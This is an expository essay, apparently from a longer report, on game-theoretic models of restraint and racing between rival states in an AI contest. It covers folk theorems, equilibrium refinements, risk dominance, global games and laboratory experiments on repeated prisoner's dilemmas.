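Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, showed that very many outcomes can remain stable in stochastic games. The main requirement is that no player can make a change irreversible. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, explain that the other players can then ensure that today's situation has little effect on the distant future, so what very patient players can get does not depend on where they start. They also extend the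 theorem to players who see only noisy public signals of each other's actions. In one of their examples, firms gain know-how by making sales and lose it by forgetting, so no lead is secure.

But if the situation changes slowly, the starting point may still matter even when players are patient. In *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, Pęski and Wiseman (2015) study players who can act very often while the situation changes at a fixed rate. They prove a folk theorem for this case, but the payoffs players can get in equilibrium typically depend on the initial situation. A state that begins behind its rival might therefore face a different range of stable outcomes from one that begins level, even if the rival's lead will eventually disappear.

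When a change is irreversible, players may have no more reason for restraint than in a game played once. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-round game is also the first round of a stochastic game that then moves permanently into another situation, where players cannot punish what happened in the first round.

The running example can include a permanent lead. Suppose that in each round when one state races alone, it has a chance q of pulling ahead for good, after which it gets 5 and its rival gets 0 forever. If both race, they stay level. A state that breaks a policy of mutual restraint gets 5 now, and from the next round on it gets either 5 forever or, if it failed to pull ahead, 1 forever. Restraint is at least as good if

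3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ[5q + (1 − q)],

which means δ must be at least 1/(2(1 − q)). A one-in-four chance of a permanent lead raises the required discount factor from 0.5 to 0.67, and a 40 percent chance raises it to 0.83. At even odds, no discount factor below 1 is enough. The gamble between 5 forever and 1 forever averages 3, the same as restraint, and the racer also gets 5 this round.

At even odds and δ = 0.9, the states could still take turns racing alone until one of them pulls ahead, so racing by both isn't yet the only outcome. The one that waits first averages 1.55, more than the 1 it would get if both raced, because it gets the next try if its rival fails. Once q reaches three quarters, this pattern fails too, and permanent racing by both is the only outcome at every discount factor, leaving aside plans in which a state randomizes in secret.

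Restraint can still be stable if the loser can recover. With δ = 0.95 and a 90 percent chance that racing alone produces a lead, breaking the agreement yields an average payoff of 4.62 if the lead is permanent, and restraint fails. If the loser instead has a 10 percent chance each year of catching up, after which both race forever, the average payoff from breaking the agreement falls to 2.38 and restraint is stable again.

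### Why disarmed peace is rare

If repetition can sustain restraint, states that talk constantly and plan for decades should manage it often. In *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023) ask why they don't. They assume that states always find the best equilibrium available, which rules out the explanation that failed diplomacy left states in a bad one. They then ask whether lasting peace without arms is an equilibrium at all.

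In one model, two countries dispute a resource that renews itself every year. Each chooses how much to spend on arms, which last only one year, and sees what the other chose. They can then divide the resource in proportion to their arms, or fight. In a war, each side's chance of winning the whole resource equals its share of the total arms, but the fighting destroys part of the resource. In this basic version, patient countries can remain disarmed and at peace forever. A discount factor of two thirds is enough to sustain that peace even if war destroys nothing.

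In an extension of the model, there are some years in which the winner of a war can pay a fixed cost to eliminate the loser and keep the whole resource from then on. Both countries know before they arm whether this is such a year. If both are disarmed, a country that buys even a few weapons is certain to win, and once it eliminates the other, no one is left to punish it. It pays for elimination once but gains every year afterward, so a more patient country has more reason to attack. As the discount factor approaches 1, lasting peace becomes impossible whatever elimination costs. The countries can still cooperate in other years, but they fight in the first year when elimination is possible.

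The table below shows the limits that the paper's formulas give when war destroys a fifth of the resource and the chance to eliminate a rival comes in one year out of ten. Costs are in multiples of the resource's yearly value. If states could not eliminate a rival, disarmed peace would be stable at all three discount factors.

| Discount factor | War is unavoidable if elimination costs less than | Disarmed peace is possible if elimination costs at least |
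|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.95 | 6.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.99 | 45 | 50 |

Between the two limits, countries can avoid war only by arming in the dangerous years. An observer might mistake this arming for preparation to attack, although its purpose is to make an attack less profitable.

As in the running example, restraint depends heavily on whether an eliminated country can recover. If it has any fixed chance of returning each year, sufficiently patient countries can again sustain disarmed peace. Less patient ones may go through cycles of peace, war and recovery.

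The historical evidence for permanent elimination is weak. Caro-Burnett and colleagues offer the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as a nearly permanent example, but Japan was a leading economy again within a few decades. Their examples of temporary elimination, such as Iraq's army after 1991 and Argentina's navy after the Falklands War, are more convincing. So the mechanism that makes peace impossible for patient states may be rare, and where defeat is temporary, peace is impossible in the model only if states are somewhat impatient.

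The model also leaves out alliances, the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, and weapons that last for years. Both fighting every year and keeping the peace until the chance of elimination comes are equilibria, and only the assumption about diplomacy selects the more peaceful one. The analysis also covers only equilibria that treat the two countries alike.

International relations scholars had already argued that force can turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. In the 1980s they disagreed about whether states care mainly about their own gains or about gaining more than their rivals. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the disagreement to the constraints states face rather than to what they want. In Powell's model, states care only about their own gains. If attacking a weaker state is worthwhile for a stronger one,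 a state can't let its rival gain more from cooperation, because the rival could use that advantage against it. If war would do too much damage to be worthwhile, the same states can cooperate.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) extends the problem to arms and war, where a state may be able to use a military advantage to make its gains permanent. Much of the earlier work on cooperation, including the enforcement stage in Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the victim of cheating always survives to retaliate.

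### Which conditions could hold for AI?

Of these conditions, a known last round is the least likely to apply to AI. Governments may expect the contest to be decided at some point, but they have no agreed date from which to reason backward.

Late detection is more plausible, at least for some kinds of racing. Large data centers are hard to hide and take a long time to build, so a rival might notice them before they give much advantage. Software improvements are easier to hide, and a government that discovers one may still need months to decide what to do. Restraint would probably be more stable if it limited things that rivals can see early.

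People disagree most about whether a lead in AI could be permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the first project to build a machine far more capable than humans might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that even a short lead in such systems could be militarily decisive. But the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects will come slowly because institutions are slow to adopt new technology. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a state that falls behind would have time to respond, and the ordinary folk theorem would apply fairly well.

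In the model, restraint depends on how likely governments think a permanent lead is. At a discount factor of 0.9, permanent restraint is stable only if both governments put the chance of gaining that lead by racing alone for one round at 44 percent or less. If either puts it higher, restraint fails for both, even if no such lead is possible.

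## Can theory itself pick one equilibrium?

Game theorists have long tried to narrow down the equilibria without collecting evidence about the players. Some add a requirement, called a refinement, that rules out equilibria they consider unreasonable. Others accept that several reasonable equilibria will remain and look for a principle that selects one.

Subgame perfection is one refinement that rules out equilibria that depend on empty threats. In the running example, permanent racing and the restraint that grim trigger supports are both subgame perfect. The refinement also can't narrow the range of average payoffs for patient states, since the folk theorem holds for subgame-perfect equilibria.

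### Ignoring the past

A much stricter refinement is Markov perfect equilibrium, a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which players react to the past only where it still affects someone's payoffs or options (Maskin and Tirole, *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, 2001). In a plain repeated game, the past never affects either. The payoff table in year 10 is the same whether or not A raced in year 9, so B's choice in year 10 cannot depend on what A did. Without reprisals to fear, each state does better by racing, so permanent racing is the only Markov perfect equilibrium, even at a discount factor of 0.99.

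Markov perfection gives a unique prediction in the repeated prisoner's dilemma only because it assumes that states don't respond to each other's past moves, which restraint in that game requires. In the stag hunt, restraint is a best response to restraint even without threats, so Markov perfection doesn't rule it out, and both restraint and racing remain equilibria.

Maskin and Tirole restrict attention to Markov strategies because these are the simplest strategies consistent with rationality and because they avoid what they call bootstrapping, where each player reacts to something only because the others do. Under grim trigger, for example, an old offense keeps both states racing only because each expects the other to race. Another reason is that Markov models have fewer parameters to estimate, and researchers can test whether the restriction fits the data.

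The economist Ariel Rubinstein objected that the restriction also makes players strangely unable to learn. In his example, a bargainer's strategy is always to demand half. If that bargainer instead demands 60 percent for 17 straight rounds, the other side still expects a demand for half in round 18. In the running example, B would expect A to race next year even if A had held back for 17 years. Maskin and Tirole reply that such learning belongs in a model where players are unsure of each other's preferences, and that a version of their concept for those models lets beliefs change.

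The refinement is also sensitive to tiny changes in the payoffs. Suppose racing leaves behind data centers that make later racing trivially cheaper. Past racing now affects payoffs, so the refinement lets states react to it, and grim trigger becomes a Markov strategy. Maskin and Tirole propose to keep only equilibria close to a Markov equilibrium of the original game, on the principle that minor causes should have minor effects. This restores racing as the prediction. It is doubtful that governments follow this principle, since they sometimes react strongly to a broken promise that did them very little harm.

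### Punishments both sides would cancel

Grim trigger is vulnerable to renegotiation, which subgame perfection does not rule out. Once A has raced, the strategy has both states race forever and get 1 a year each, when they could get 3. Neither would abandon the punishment alone, but B's diplomats could propose to overlook the offense, and both states would gain by agreeing. If A expects this before it races, the threat no longer deters it.

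*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) turned this objection into a refinement. An equilibrium can lead to many situations, depending on who has cheated and when. It is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of these situations is better for both players than another. Grim trigger fails because both states prefer the restraint they started with to the punishment. Permanent racing passes because it never leads to anything but more racing. Farrell had conjectured in 1983 that nothing else would pass in the prisoner's dilemma.

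Eric van Damme's *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989) disproved the conjecture, using punishments that benefit the punisher. In the running example, if A cheats, A must show restraint for the next year while B races. Then both return to restraint. If A races during its year of punishment, the punishment starts again.

At a discount factor of 0.9, B averages 3.2 from the start of A's penance, more than the 3 it would get by forgiving A at once, so it has no reason to renegotiate. A complies because serving the penance gives it an average of 2.7. If A raced instead, it would get 1 that year and still have to serve the penance, for an average of 2.53. Cheating in the first place would average 2.93, slightly less than the 3 from steady restraint.

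A single year of penance deters cheating when the discount factor is at least two thirds. Less patient states need harsher penance. At 0.5, for example, they could toss a public coin after each year of penance to decide whether A must serve another. With the right odds, penance can sustain restraint at any discount factor of 0.5 or more, the same range as grim trigger. In their published reply, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin credit van Damme with showing that the two ranges are the same in the prisoner's dilemma. So the refinement changes the threat that sustains restraint, but not how patient states must be. When states are patient, every other payoff combination above the minmax levels that the folk theorem allows also remains possible.

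It has far more effect in the embargo game, where repetition could trap patient states in arrangements worse than ordinary trade. B can punish A only by imposing an embargo, from which B loses three times as much as A. Any arrangement that gives the states less than full trade would sooner or later lead to a punishment that both wanted to cancel, so full trade is the only outcome that meets Farrell and Maskin's conditions.

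Farrell and Maskin also define a stronger test. An equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if it passes the weak test and never leads to a situation that is worse for both players than some other equilibrium that passes the weak test. For very patient players in the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves only efficient outcomes, in which neither player can gain unless the other loses. It rules out permanent racing and taking turns, because both states prefer steady restraint. But it allows the lopsided pattern in which A races every other year while B always restrains, because that pattern is efficient, as is equal restraint. A's average payoff could be anything between 1 and 4.33.

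The strong test therefore rules out permanent racing, which is the only equilibrium that Markov perfection allows in the same game. An analyst could defend either refinement as a requirement of rationality, but the two give opposite forecasts.

In some games, including one in which two patient firms compete on price, no equilibrium passes the strong test. Farrell and Maskin doubt that either test suits games with three or more players, because some of the players might renegotiate without the rest. Other theorists have defined renegotiation differently. In 1988, Peter DeMarzo assumed that any player could insist at any time on returning to the original agreement. Under that assumption, equilibria in a class of two-player games can again give patient players every payoff above their minmax levels.

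### What an unexpected move reveals

So far we have assumed that both states know each other's payoffs. When they don't, a state's actions also affect what others believe about its payoffs, and an equilibrium has to specify what observers would conclude from an action they did not expect. Refinements for such games restrict those conclusions.

Barry Nalebuff's *Rational Deterrence in an Imperfect World* (1991) applies them to a state deciding whether to intervene abroad, partly to look strong. Intervention brings a benefit x that everyone can see and a cost c that only the state knows. Others think every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The state also places weight a on having a reputation for low costs.

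Suppose x is 0.2 and a is 0.5. In one equilibrium the state intervenes if its cost is below 0.45. Observers then infer an average cost of 0.225 if it intervenes and 0.725 if it stays out. The difference of 0.5 is worth 0.25 to the state, and adding the direct benefit of 0.2 gives the cutoff of 0.45.

In another equilibrium the state never intervenes, because observers would infer from intervention that the state was desperate and had the highest possible cost. The damage to its reputation would then be 0.25, more than the direct benefit. Since intervention never occurs in this equilibrium, no evidence contradicts the observers' odd belief.

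Sequential equilibrium, a refinement that David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, allows both equilibria. Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry's stricter perfect sequential equilibrium (1986) rules out the one without intervention. If observers concluded from an intervention that the state's cost was below 0.36, exactly the states with costs below 0.36 would gain by intervening. Because that conclusion would be correct, observers should draw it. A state with a cost of 0.3 should therefore intervene under the stricter refinement, though staying out is equally rational under sequential equilibrium.

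Nalebuff acknowledged that the stricter refinement has limits. In some games no equilibrium satisfies it. In this model it still permits an equilibrium without intervention if intervening has a direct net cost and reputation matters little.

In *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, a critique of formal theory in security studies, Walt (1999) used Nalebuff's article to show that a model's prediction can depend on the choice of refinement. Walt added that game theorists may have been losing interest in ever finer refinements, partly because they had no good way to choose between them. The choice matters because refinements can disagree, as two do in the running example.

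### The better outcome and the safer one

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to build a theory that selects one equilibrium in every game. *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) uses two criteria that researchers still use, unlike the rest of the theory. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player a higher payoff. It risk-dominates another if it is safer to play when the players are unsure what the others will do. In a symmetric two-player game with two options, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose option has the higher expected payoff against a rival who is equally likely to choose either.

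In the stag hunt, restraint always payoff-dominates racing, because both states get 3 instead of 1. If a lone racer gets 2, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, since each state should restrain if it thinks its rival is more than one-half likely to do so. If a lone racer gets 2.5, that threshold rises to two thirds, so racing becomes risk-dominant and the two criteria disagree. Harsanyi and Selten gave priority to payoff dominance in their book, but Harsanyi dropped it from a later theory in 1995 and relied on risk instead.

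The same comparison works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma if each state chooses at the outset between grim trigger and always racing. These are the average payoffs to the state choosing the row:

| | Rival plays grim trigger | Rival always races |
|---|---|---|
| **Play grim trigger** | 3 | δ |
| **Always race** | 5 − 4δ | 1 |

A state that plays grim trigger against a constant racer gets 0 in the first round and 1 from then on, which averages δ. A constant racer facing grim trigger gets 5 once and then 1. If p is the probability that the rival plays grim trigger, restraint is at least as good when

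3p + δ(1 − p) ≥ (5 − 4δ)p + (1 − p),

which means that p must be at least (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

| Discount factor | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to restrain |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.55 | 69% |
| 0.60 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 27% |
| 0.80 | 14% |
| 0.90 | 6% |

Restraint is an equilibrium from 0.5 but risk-dominant only above 0.6. Between those values, both states would prefer joint restraint and neither would break it once established, but racing is the safer choice for a state that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or show restraint. In the earlier example with a yearly chance of a decisive win, restraint is an equilibrium if that chance is below about 47 percent, but risk-dominant only below about 37 percent.

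Risk dominance also depends on a payoff that the equilibrium condition leaves out: what a state gets if it restrains alone. Grim trigger is an equilibrium at discount factors of 0.5 or more whether that state gets 0 or loses 5, because in equilibrium nobody restrains alone. But a state that isn't sure of its rival has to consider that loss. If the loss is 5, restraint is risk-dominant only when the discount factor is above 0.8. Jervis listed the harm from being exploited among the conditions that make cooperation less likely, and this calculation gives one reason it should matter even between patient states.

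Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners’ other Dilemma*, use this kind of comparison to measure how risky cooperation is. In an earlier working paper, they found that over a significant range of payoffs and discount factors, every cooperative equilibrium is riskier than always defecting (here, always racing). They concluded that cooperation is often implausible even where it is an equilibrium. Experimenters have since used the same threshold to explain when subjects cooperate.

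The calculation assumes that each state considers only two plans and expects its rival to choose between the same two, but the folk theorem allows many others. Payoff dominance doesn't help with most of them, because it can only select an equilibrium that is better for both states. For example, A prefers the pattern in which it races every other year, while B prefers equal restraint.

### Small doubts about the payoffs

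Harsanyi and Selten proposed their criteria as principles of rational choice. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme derived risk dominance from a more basic assumption, that each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs. They showed that this can leave only one equilibrium.

Suppose racing in the original stag hunt lowers a state's payoff by k, perhaps because of accidents. If racing has side benefits instead, k is negative. When k is above 1, restraint is better whatever the rival does, and when k is below −1, racing is better. When k is between −1 and 1 and both states know it exactly, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria.

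Now suppose neither state knows anything about k beforehand, and each gets its own estimate, which can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. A state whose estimate is above 1 will restrain. A state whose estimate is 0.9 sees a 12.5 percent chance that its rival's estimate is above 1. At that estimate, restraint is worthwhile if the rival has even a 5 percent chance of restraining, so the state restrains too. Its rival can work this out, which makes restraint worthwhile at slightly lower estimates.

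The argument continues in smaller and smaller steps until the estimate reaches 0. At k = 0, a state thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it expects restraint with probability one half and is indifferent between restraint and racing. The same reasoning, starting from estimates below −1 and working upward, also stops at 0. In the only equilibrium, each state makes the risk-dominant choice, which is restraint if its estimate is above 0 and racing if it is below. Making the estimates more accurate doesn't restore the other equilibrium as long as some private error remains.

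Slight uncertainty about payoffs can leave a game with only one equilibrium. This may be the most convincing argument for selecting an equilibrium by theory alone, since governments never know each other's payoffs exactly. In 1998, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied it to currency crises, in which each speculator wants to attack a currency only if enough others do.

But the result depends on what each government knows about the other's information. If both read the same precise public report on the cost of racing, each knows what the other has read, and both equilibria return. The report can contain some error and still have this effect if it is accurate enough relative to each government's private information. Official statements and shared technical assessments could therefore make an AI rivalry less predictable, even though each government would know more.

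Governments also create public information when they act. In *Signaling in a Global Game* (2006), George-Marios Angeletos, Christian Hellwig and Alessandro Pavan added a policymaker who can take a costly step, such as raising interest rates to defend a currency, before others decide whether to attack. Because the step reveals something about the policymaker's strength, the game again has several equilibria. In one, the policymaker never takes the step. In others, it does so when its strength is in a middle range, and market expectations determine how large the step must be.

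Weinstein and Yildiz (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games*, proved a more damaging result for repeated games, which they call an unrefinable folk theorem. It concerns small changes in what players believe about the payoffs, about each other's beliefs about the payoffs, and so on. If players are sufficiently patient, then for any feasible payoffs strictly inside the region above the minmax levels, some small change of this kind makes those payoffs the only possible ones. The result assumes that players are rational, believe each other to be rational, and so on without end. In the running example, one such change would leave only payoffs close to those of permanent restraint, and another would leave only payoffs close to those of permanent racing.

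An analyst might know almost exactly what each government thinks about the payoffs, what it thinks the other thinks, and so on for 20 levels. Under the theorem, differences at higher levels could still completely change the outcome. A refinement that rules out an outcome would then be wrong in a situation the analyst couldn't distinguish from the real one. Weinstein and Yildiz show that this remains true even if everyone knows for certain that the game is repeated and what the discount factor is.

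However, the beliefs that produce a given outcome may be very contrived, and real governments may never hold them. Wang (2026), in *Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, shows that predictions can become sharper when an analyst allows only certain doubts and treats everything else as known. In one application, each of two players who would normally choose at the same time is unsure whether the other can see its move. The analyst can then safely narrow the prediction to two moves for each player: the one it would choose if its rival could see it and respond, and its best reply to the rival's corresponding move.

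In the stag hunt, both of these are restraint. If B can see A's choice, A gets 3 by restraining, because B follows, and only 1 by racing. Restraining is still better for A if racing brings a side benefit of 0.2, but private doubts about the payoffs then lead both states to race. Small doubts can therefore remove one of the two equilibria, but which one depends on what the states are unsure about.

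### Rare mistakes over a long time

Another approach drops the assumption that players reason their way to an equilibrium. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), and Peyton Young, in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), studied populations whose members usually respond well to what others have recently done but occasionally make mistakes. If mistakes are very rare, the population will, over a long enough period, spend nearly all its time in the equilibria that are hardest to upset, which theorists call stochastically stable. In symmetric games with two players and two options, these are typically the risk-dominant equilibria.

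Ten hypothetical states play the stag hunt where the lone racer gets 2.5. Each year every state chooses the best response to last year's mix of choices, so it restrains if at least seven of the ten did. Four simultaneous mistakes are enough to turn universal restraint into a general race, but ending that race takes seven. Racing is therefore the stable outcome in the long run, although every state would prefer restraint.

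The long run can take a very long time to arrive. If each state has a 1 percent chance of making a mistake each year, four or more will make one in the same year only about once in 500,000 years, so a group that began with restraint would in practice keep it. With a 10 percent chance, restraint would break down about once in 78 years and racing would end about once in 110,000 years. The theory might then be useful for understanding a rivalry that lasts for generations, but few people expect competition over advanced AI to last that long.

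The theory also needs a population of some size. If there are only two states and each responds to the other's last move, a single mistake can disturb either equilibrium, so the theory can't select between them. In a contest between two or three governments, what happened at the start will probably matter more than which equilibrium is harder to upset.

### Explaining beliefs instead

Refinements and selection theories nearly all assume that players end up in some equilibrium. In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, Anthony DiGiovanni disputes this for bargaining between advanced AI systems. In a Nash equilibrium, each side's strategy is a best response to what the other will actually do. DiGiovanni argues that bargainers may have a reason to avoid learning what the other will do before they commit themselves.

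Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, want to divide a resource. Each chooses a program that sets its demands, which can depend on the other's program, and incompatible demands lead to conflict. Bob could avoid conflict by reading Alice's program before choosing its own. But a bargainer that reads first is probably willing to adapt, so Alice has an incentive to write a program that demands more from anyone who has read it. Bob may then do better, by its own estimate, to commit without reading Alice's program and accept some risk of conflict. Alice could similarly write a program that exploits one that automatically lowers its demands after a conflict.

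DiGiovanni considers the reply that rational agents will learn to predict each other from past behavior. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that, under certain conditions, rational players in a repeated game learn to play an equilibrium. DiGiovanni answers that past behavior may come from situations with much lower stakes, and that it doesn't determine what to expect in a new situation. DiGiovanni also quotes the economist David Pearce, who wrote in 1984 that tradition can't guide predictions where no precedent exists, as with nuclear war between superpowers.

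Another reply is that rational agents can predict each other by examining their own reasoning. DiGiovanni thinks this would work only within groups of agents that reason in very similar ways, and that rationality alone doesn't make agents that similar.

DiGiovanni therefore proposes treating each side as an individual deciding under uncertainty, and asking what it would plausibly believe about the other and why. The grim trigger calculation already takes this approach. At a discount factor of 0.9, a state considering only grim trigger and constant racing should choose grim trigger if it sees at least a 6 percent chance that its rival will do the same. An analyst with evidence that both governments put the chance at least that high could predict restraint without first deciding which equilibrium they are in. At a discount factor of 0.55, the analyst would need evidence that both put it at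 69 percent or more, and governments in a serious rivalry will rarely trust each other that much.

An analyst who drops the equilibrium assumption also loses some predictive power, because mistaken beliefs can lead one state to race alone even in the stag hunt. The approach is useful only if something limits what states are likely to believe. DiGiovanni suggests looking at pressures that favor some beliefs over others, and at what makes one strategy stand out to both sides.

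## What do people do when restraint and racing are both stable?

Experimenters can set the payoffs and the chance of another round, then watch what people do. Thousands of people have played repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money in laboratories, many of them in games where permanent restraint and permanent racing are both equilibria.

### Rolling a die for the next round

Laboratories can't run endless games, so experimenters use a random ending to create the same incentives. After each round, a die roll or a computer determines whether the same two players will play again. If the chance of continuing is always three in four, the players never know during a round whether it is the last, and their discount factor is 0.75. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978.

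A higher chance of another round also makes the average game longer, so people might restrain more simply because they expect more rounds. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, separated the two effects in an experiment with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half the sessions, a student publicly rolled a four-sided die after each round, and the chance of another round was zero, one half or three quarters. In the other half, games had a known length of one, two or four rounds, the average lengths under the three dice rules. The options had neutral labels. (Restraint and racing here stand for what experimenters call cooperation and defection.)

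Each student played a series of matches, each a complete repeated game with one partner. From the fourth match on, 46 percent restrained in the first round when the chance of another round was three quarters, compared with 35 percent when they knew the match would last four rounds. In the fourth round the gap was much wider, at 35 percent against 11, and 11 percent is about the rate in games played only once. People evidently responded to the possibility of future rounds and not just to the length of the game.

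Dal Bó also used two slightly different payoff tables. When the chance of another round was one half, mutual restraint was an equilibrium under one table but not the other. Both players restrained in 19 percent of rounds under the table where it was an equilibrium and in 3 percent under the other.

Under the second table, players could still have sustained taking turns racing alone, but they showed only slight signs of doing so. One player raced alone in 29 percent of rounds, compared with 26 percent under the table that ruled out such turns, and the difference could easily be chance. Players could have coordinated using a screen at the front of the room that showed a new random number every ten seconds, but they seem to have ignored it. The folk theorem allows many elaborate arrangements, and people who can't talk to each other may find few of them.

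### How much confidence restraint requires

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) gave people much more practice. Its 266 participants, students at New York University, each played between 23 and 77 matches with changing partners. If only one player raced, the racer earned 50 points and the other player 12. If both raced, each earned 25. If both showed restraint, each earned 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the version of the game. The chance of another round also varied, and was either one half or three quarters. Three separate groups played each of the six combinations.

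The third column of the table gives the belief threshold, which is how confident a player must be in the partner's restraint for grim trigger to beat always racing. Restraint is risk-dominant, or the safer choice, when this threshold is below 50 percent.

| Chance of another round | Points for mutual restraint | Belief threshold | Restrained in round 1, first match | Restrained in round 1, all matches |
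|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | Restraint never pays | 34% | 10% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

In the first match, people's behavior depended little on the incentives. With practice, they chose restraint more often where the threshold was low and less often where it was high. In matches that began after about 110 rounds of play, the rate of first-round restraint was 6 percent where restraint was not an equilibrium, 22 percent where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, and 71 percent where it was both.

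Restraint thus seems to last only rarely when it is not an equilibrium, and it often declines even when it is. It was an equilibrium for 15 of the 18 groups. In eight of those it was less common in the last match than in the first, and in seven it was more common. It declined even in three of the nine groups for which it was risk-dominant. Only under the most favorable combination, shown in the last row, did all three groups reach high levels of restraint.

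These patterns hold in a much larger dataset. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled experiments from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants, 157,170 choices and 32 combinations of payoffs and chances of another round. In the first round of the seventh match, 49 percent of participants chose restraint where mutual restraint was an equilibrium and 14 percent where it wasn't. Dividing the games by whether restraint was risk-dominant widens the gap slightly, to 56 percent and 16 percent. Where restraint was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people chose it about as rarely as in games played once.

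Risk dominance only partly explains how often people restrain. In two of the pooled games, the chance of another round was seven in eight and restraint was risk-dominant, yet 86 percent of players restrained in one and only about a third in the other. The main difference was the loss from restraining alone. If mutual restraint is worth 1 and mutual racing 0, a player who restrained alone lost a third of a point in the first game and 3.5 points in the second. The belief threshold was about 5 percent in the first and 35 percent in the second. How far the threshold falls below one half therefore matters too, and restraint becomes very common only when it requires little confidence in the partner.

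In the running example, experienced players would probably choose restraint often when the discount factor is 0.9 and the threshold is 6 percent, but rarely when the discount factor is 0.55 and the threshold is 69 percent.

Considering only two plans simplifies less in practice than it seems to in theory. In 15 of the 17 experimental treatments for which Dal Bó and Fréchette report strategy estimates, always racing, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together account for most of the strategies people used. Tit-for-tat leads to the same threshold as grim trigger because the two behave identically against someone who always races. Many people therefore sustain restraint with tit-for-tat, which often isn't subgame perfect.

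### The same payoffs, different outcomes

If payoffs alone determined behavior, groups playing the same game would show roughly the same amount of restraint. In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) tried to predict how much restraint a session would produce before seeing any of its play. They used 161 sessions from 17 papers, including most of the data that Dal Bó and Fréchette had pooled.

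Their model has only six parameters. In it, people learn from experience only how to open a match. After opening with either restraint or a race, they become more likely to open the same way again, and the more they earned in that match, the larger the effect. After the first round, everyone follows the same fixed rule, which depends on what happened in the previous round.

That rule fits the data well. People restrained 97 percent of the time after mutual restraint and 5 percent of the time after mutual racing. When only one player had raced, each player restrained in the next round about a third of the time. If the two choose independently at those rates, a pair that begins with one racing and one restraining is over four times as likely to settle into mutual racing as into mutual restraint. The opening round therefore largely determines the rest of the match.

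In sessions held back for testing, the model's predictions of the average rate of restraint were typically off by about 12 percentage points. The typical error was 23 points when always guessing the overall average, and 14 points for a formula that uses only the gap between the discount factor and the level at which restraint becomes risk-dominant. More flexible machine-learning methods did no better than the small model, and they did worse on kinds of games that were missing from their training data.

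Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder found that opening restraint tends to become more common over a session when the discount factor is more than 0.15 above the risk-dominance level, and less common when it is below that level. In between, the frequency of opening restraint stays at around half. In the running example, where the risk-dominance level is 0.6, restraint should become more common as players gain experience if the discount factor is above 0.75, and less common if it is below 0.6.

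Between 0.6 and 0.75, chance matters a great deal. The researchers simulated groups of people playing games in this range, all with the same way of learning and the same payoffs. The groups differed only in who happened to meet whom and what people happened to choose, yet even after 10,000 matches, the middle 90 percent of outcomes ranged from no restraint to 79 percent. In one example, a player starts with a 43 percent chance of opening with restraint. Five rounds of mutual restraint raise that chance to 66 percent. If the player instead races against a restrained partner and then spends four rounds in mutual racing, it falls to 31 percent.

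Real players show similar effects. In the pooled data, people were 12 percentage points more likely to open a match with restraint if their previous partner had opened that way. They were also 6 points more likely to do so after a 15-round match than after a 5-round one, even though match length was random and they usually had a new partner in the next match.

Cooperation also depends on who is in the group. Eugenio Proto and coauthors sorted people into groups by intelligence and found that the more intelligent groups sustained more cooperation in the long run. *Social preferences under the shadow of the future* reports experiments in which people who cared more about others' payoffs could sustain high levels of cooperation when they played only among themselves. Payoffs predict behavior quite well at the extremes, but predicting it in the middle range also requires knowing the players and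 their history.

### An AI race in the laboratory

Most of these experiments used abstract choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), online participants played companies in a technological race. Each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

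The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each. But a player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. The main regressions cover 338 participants.

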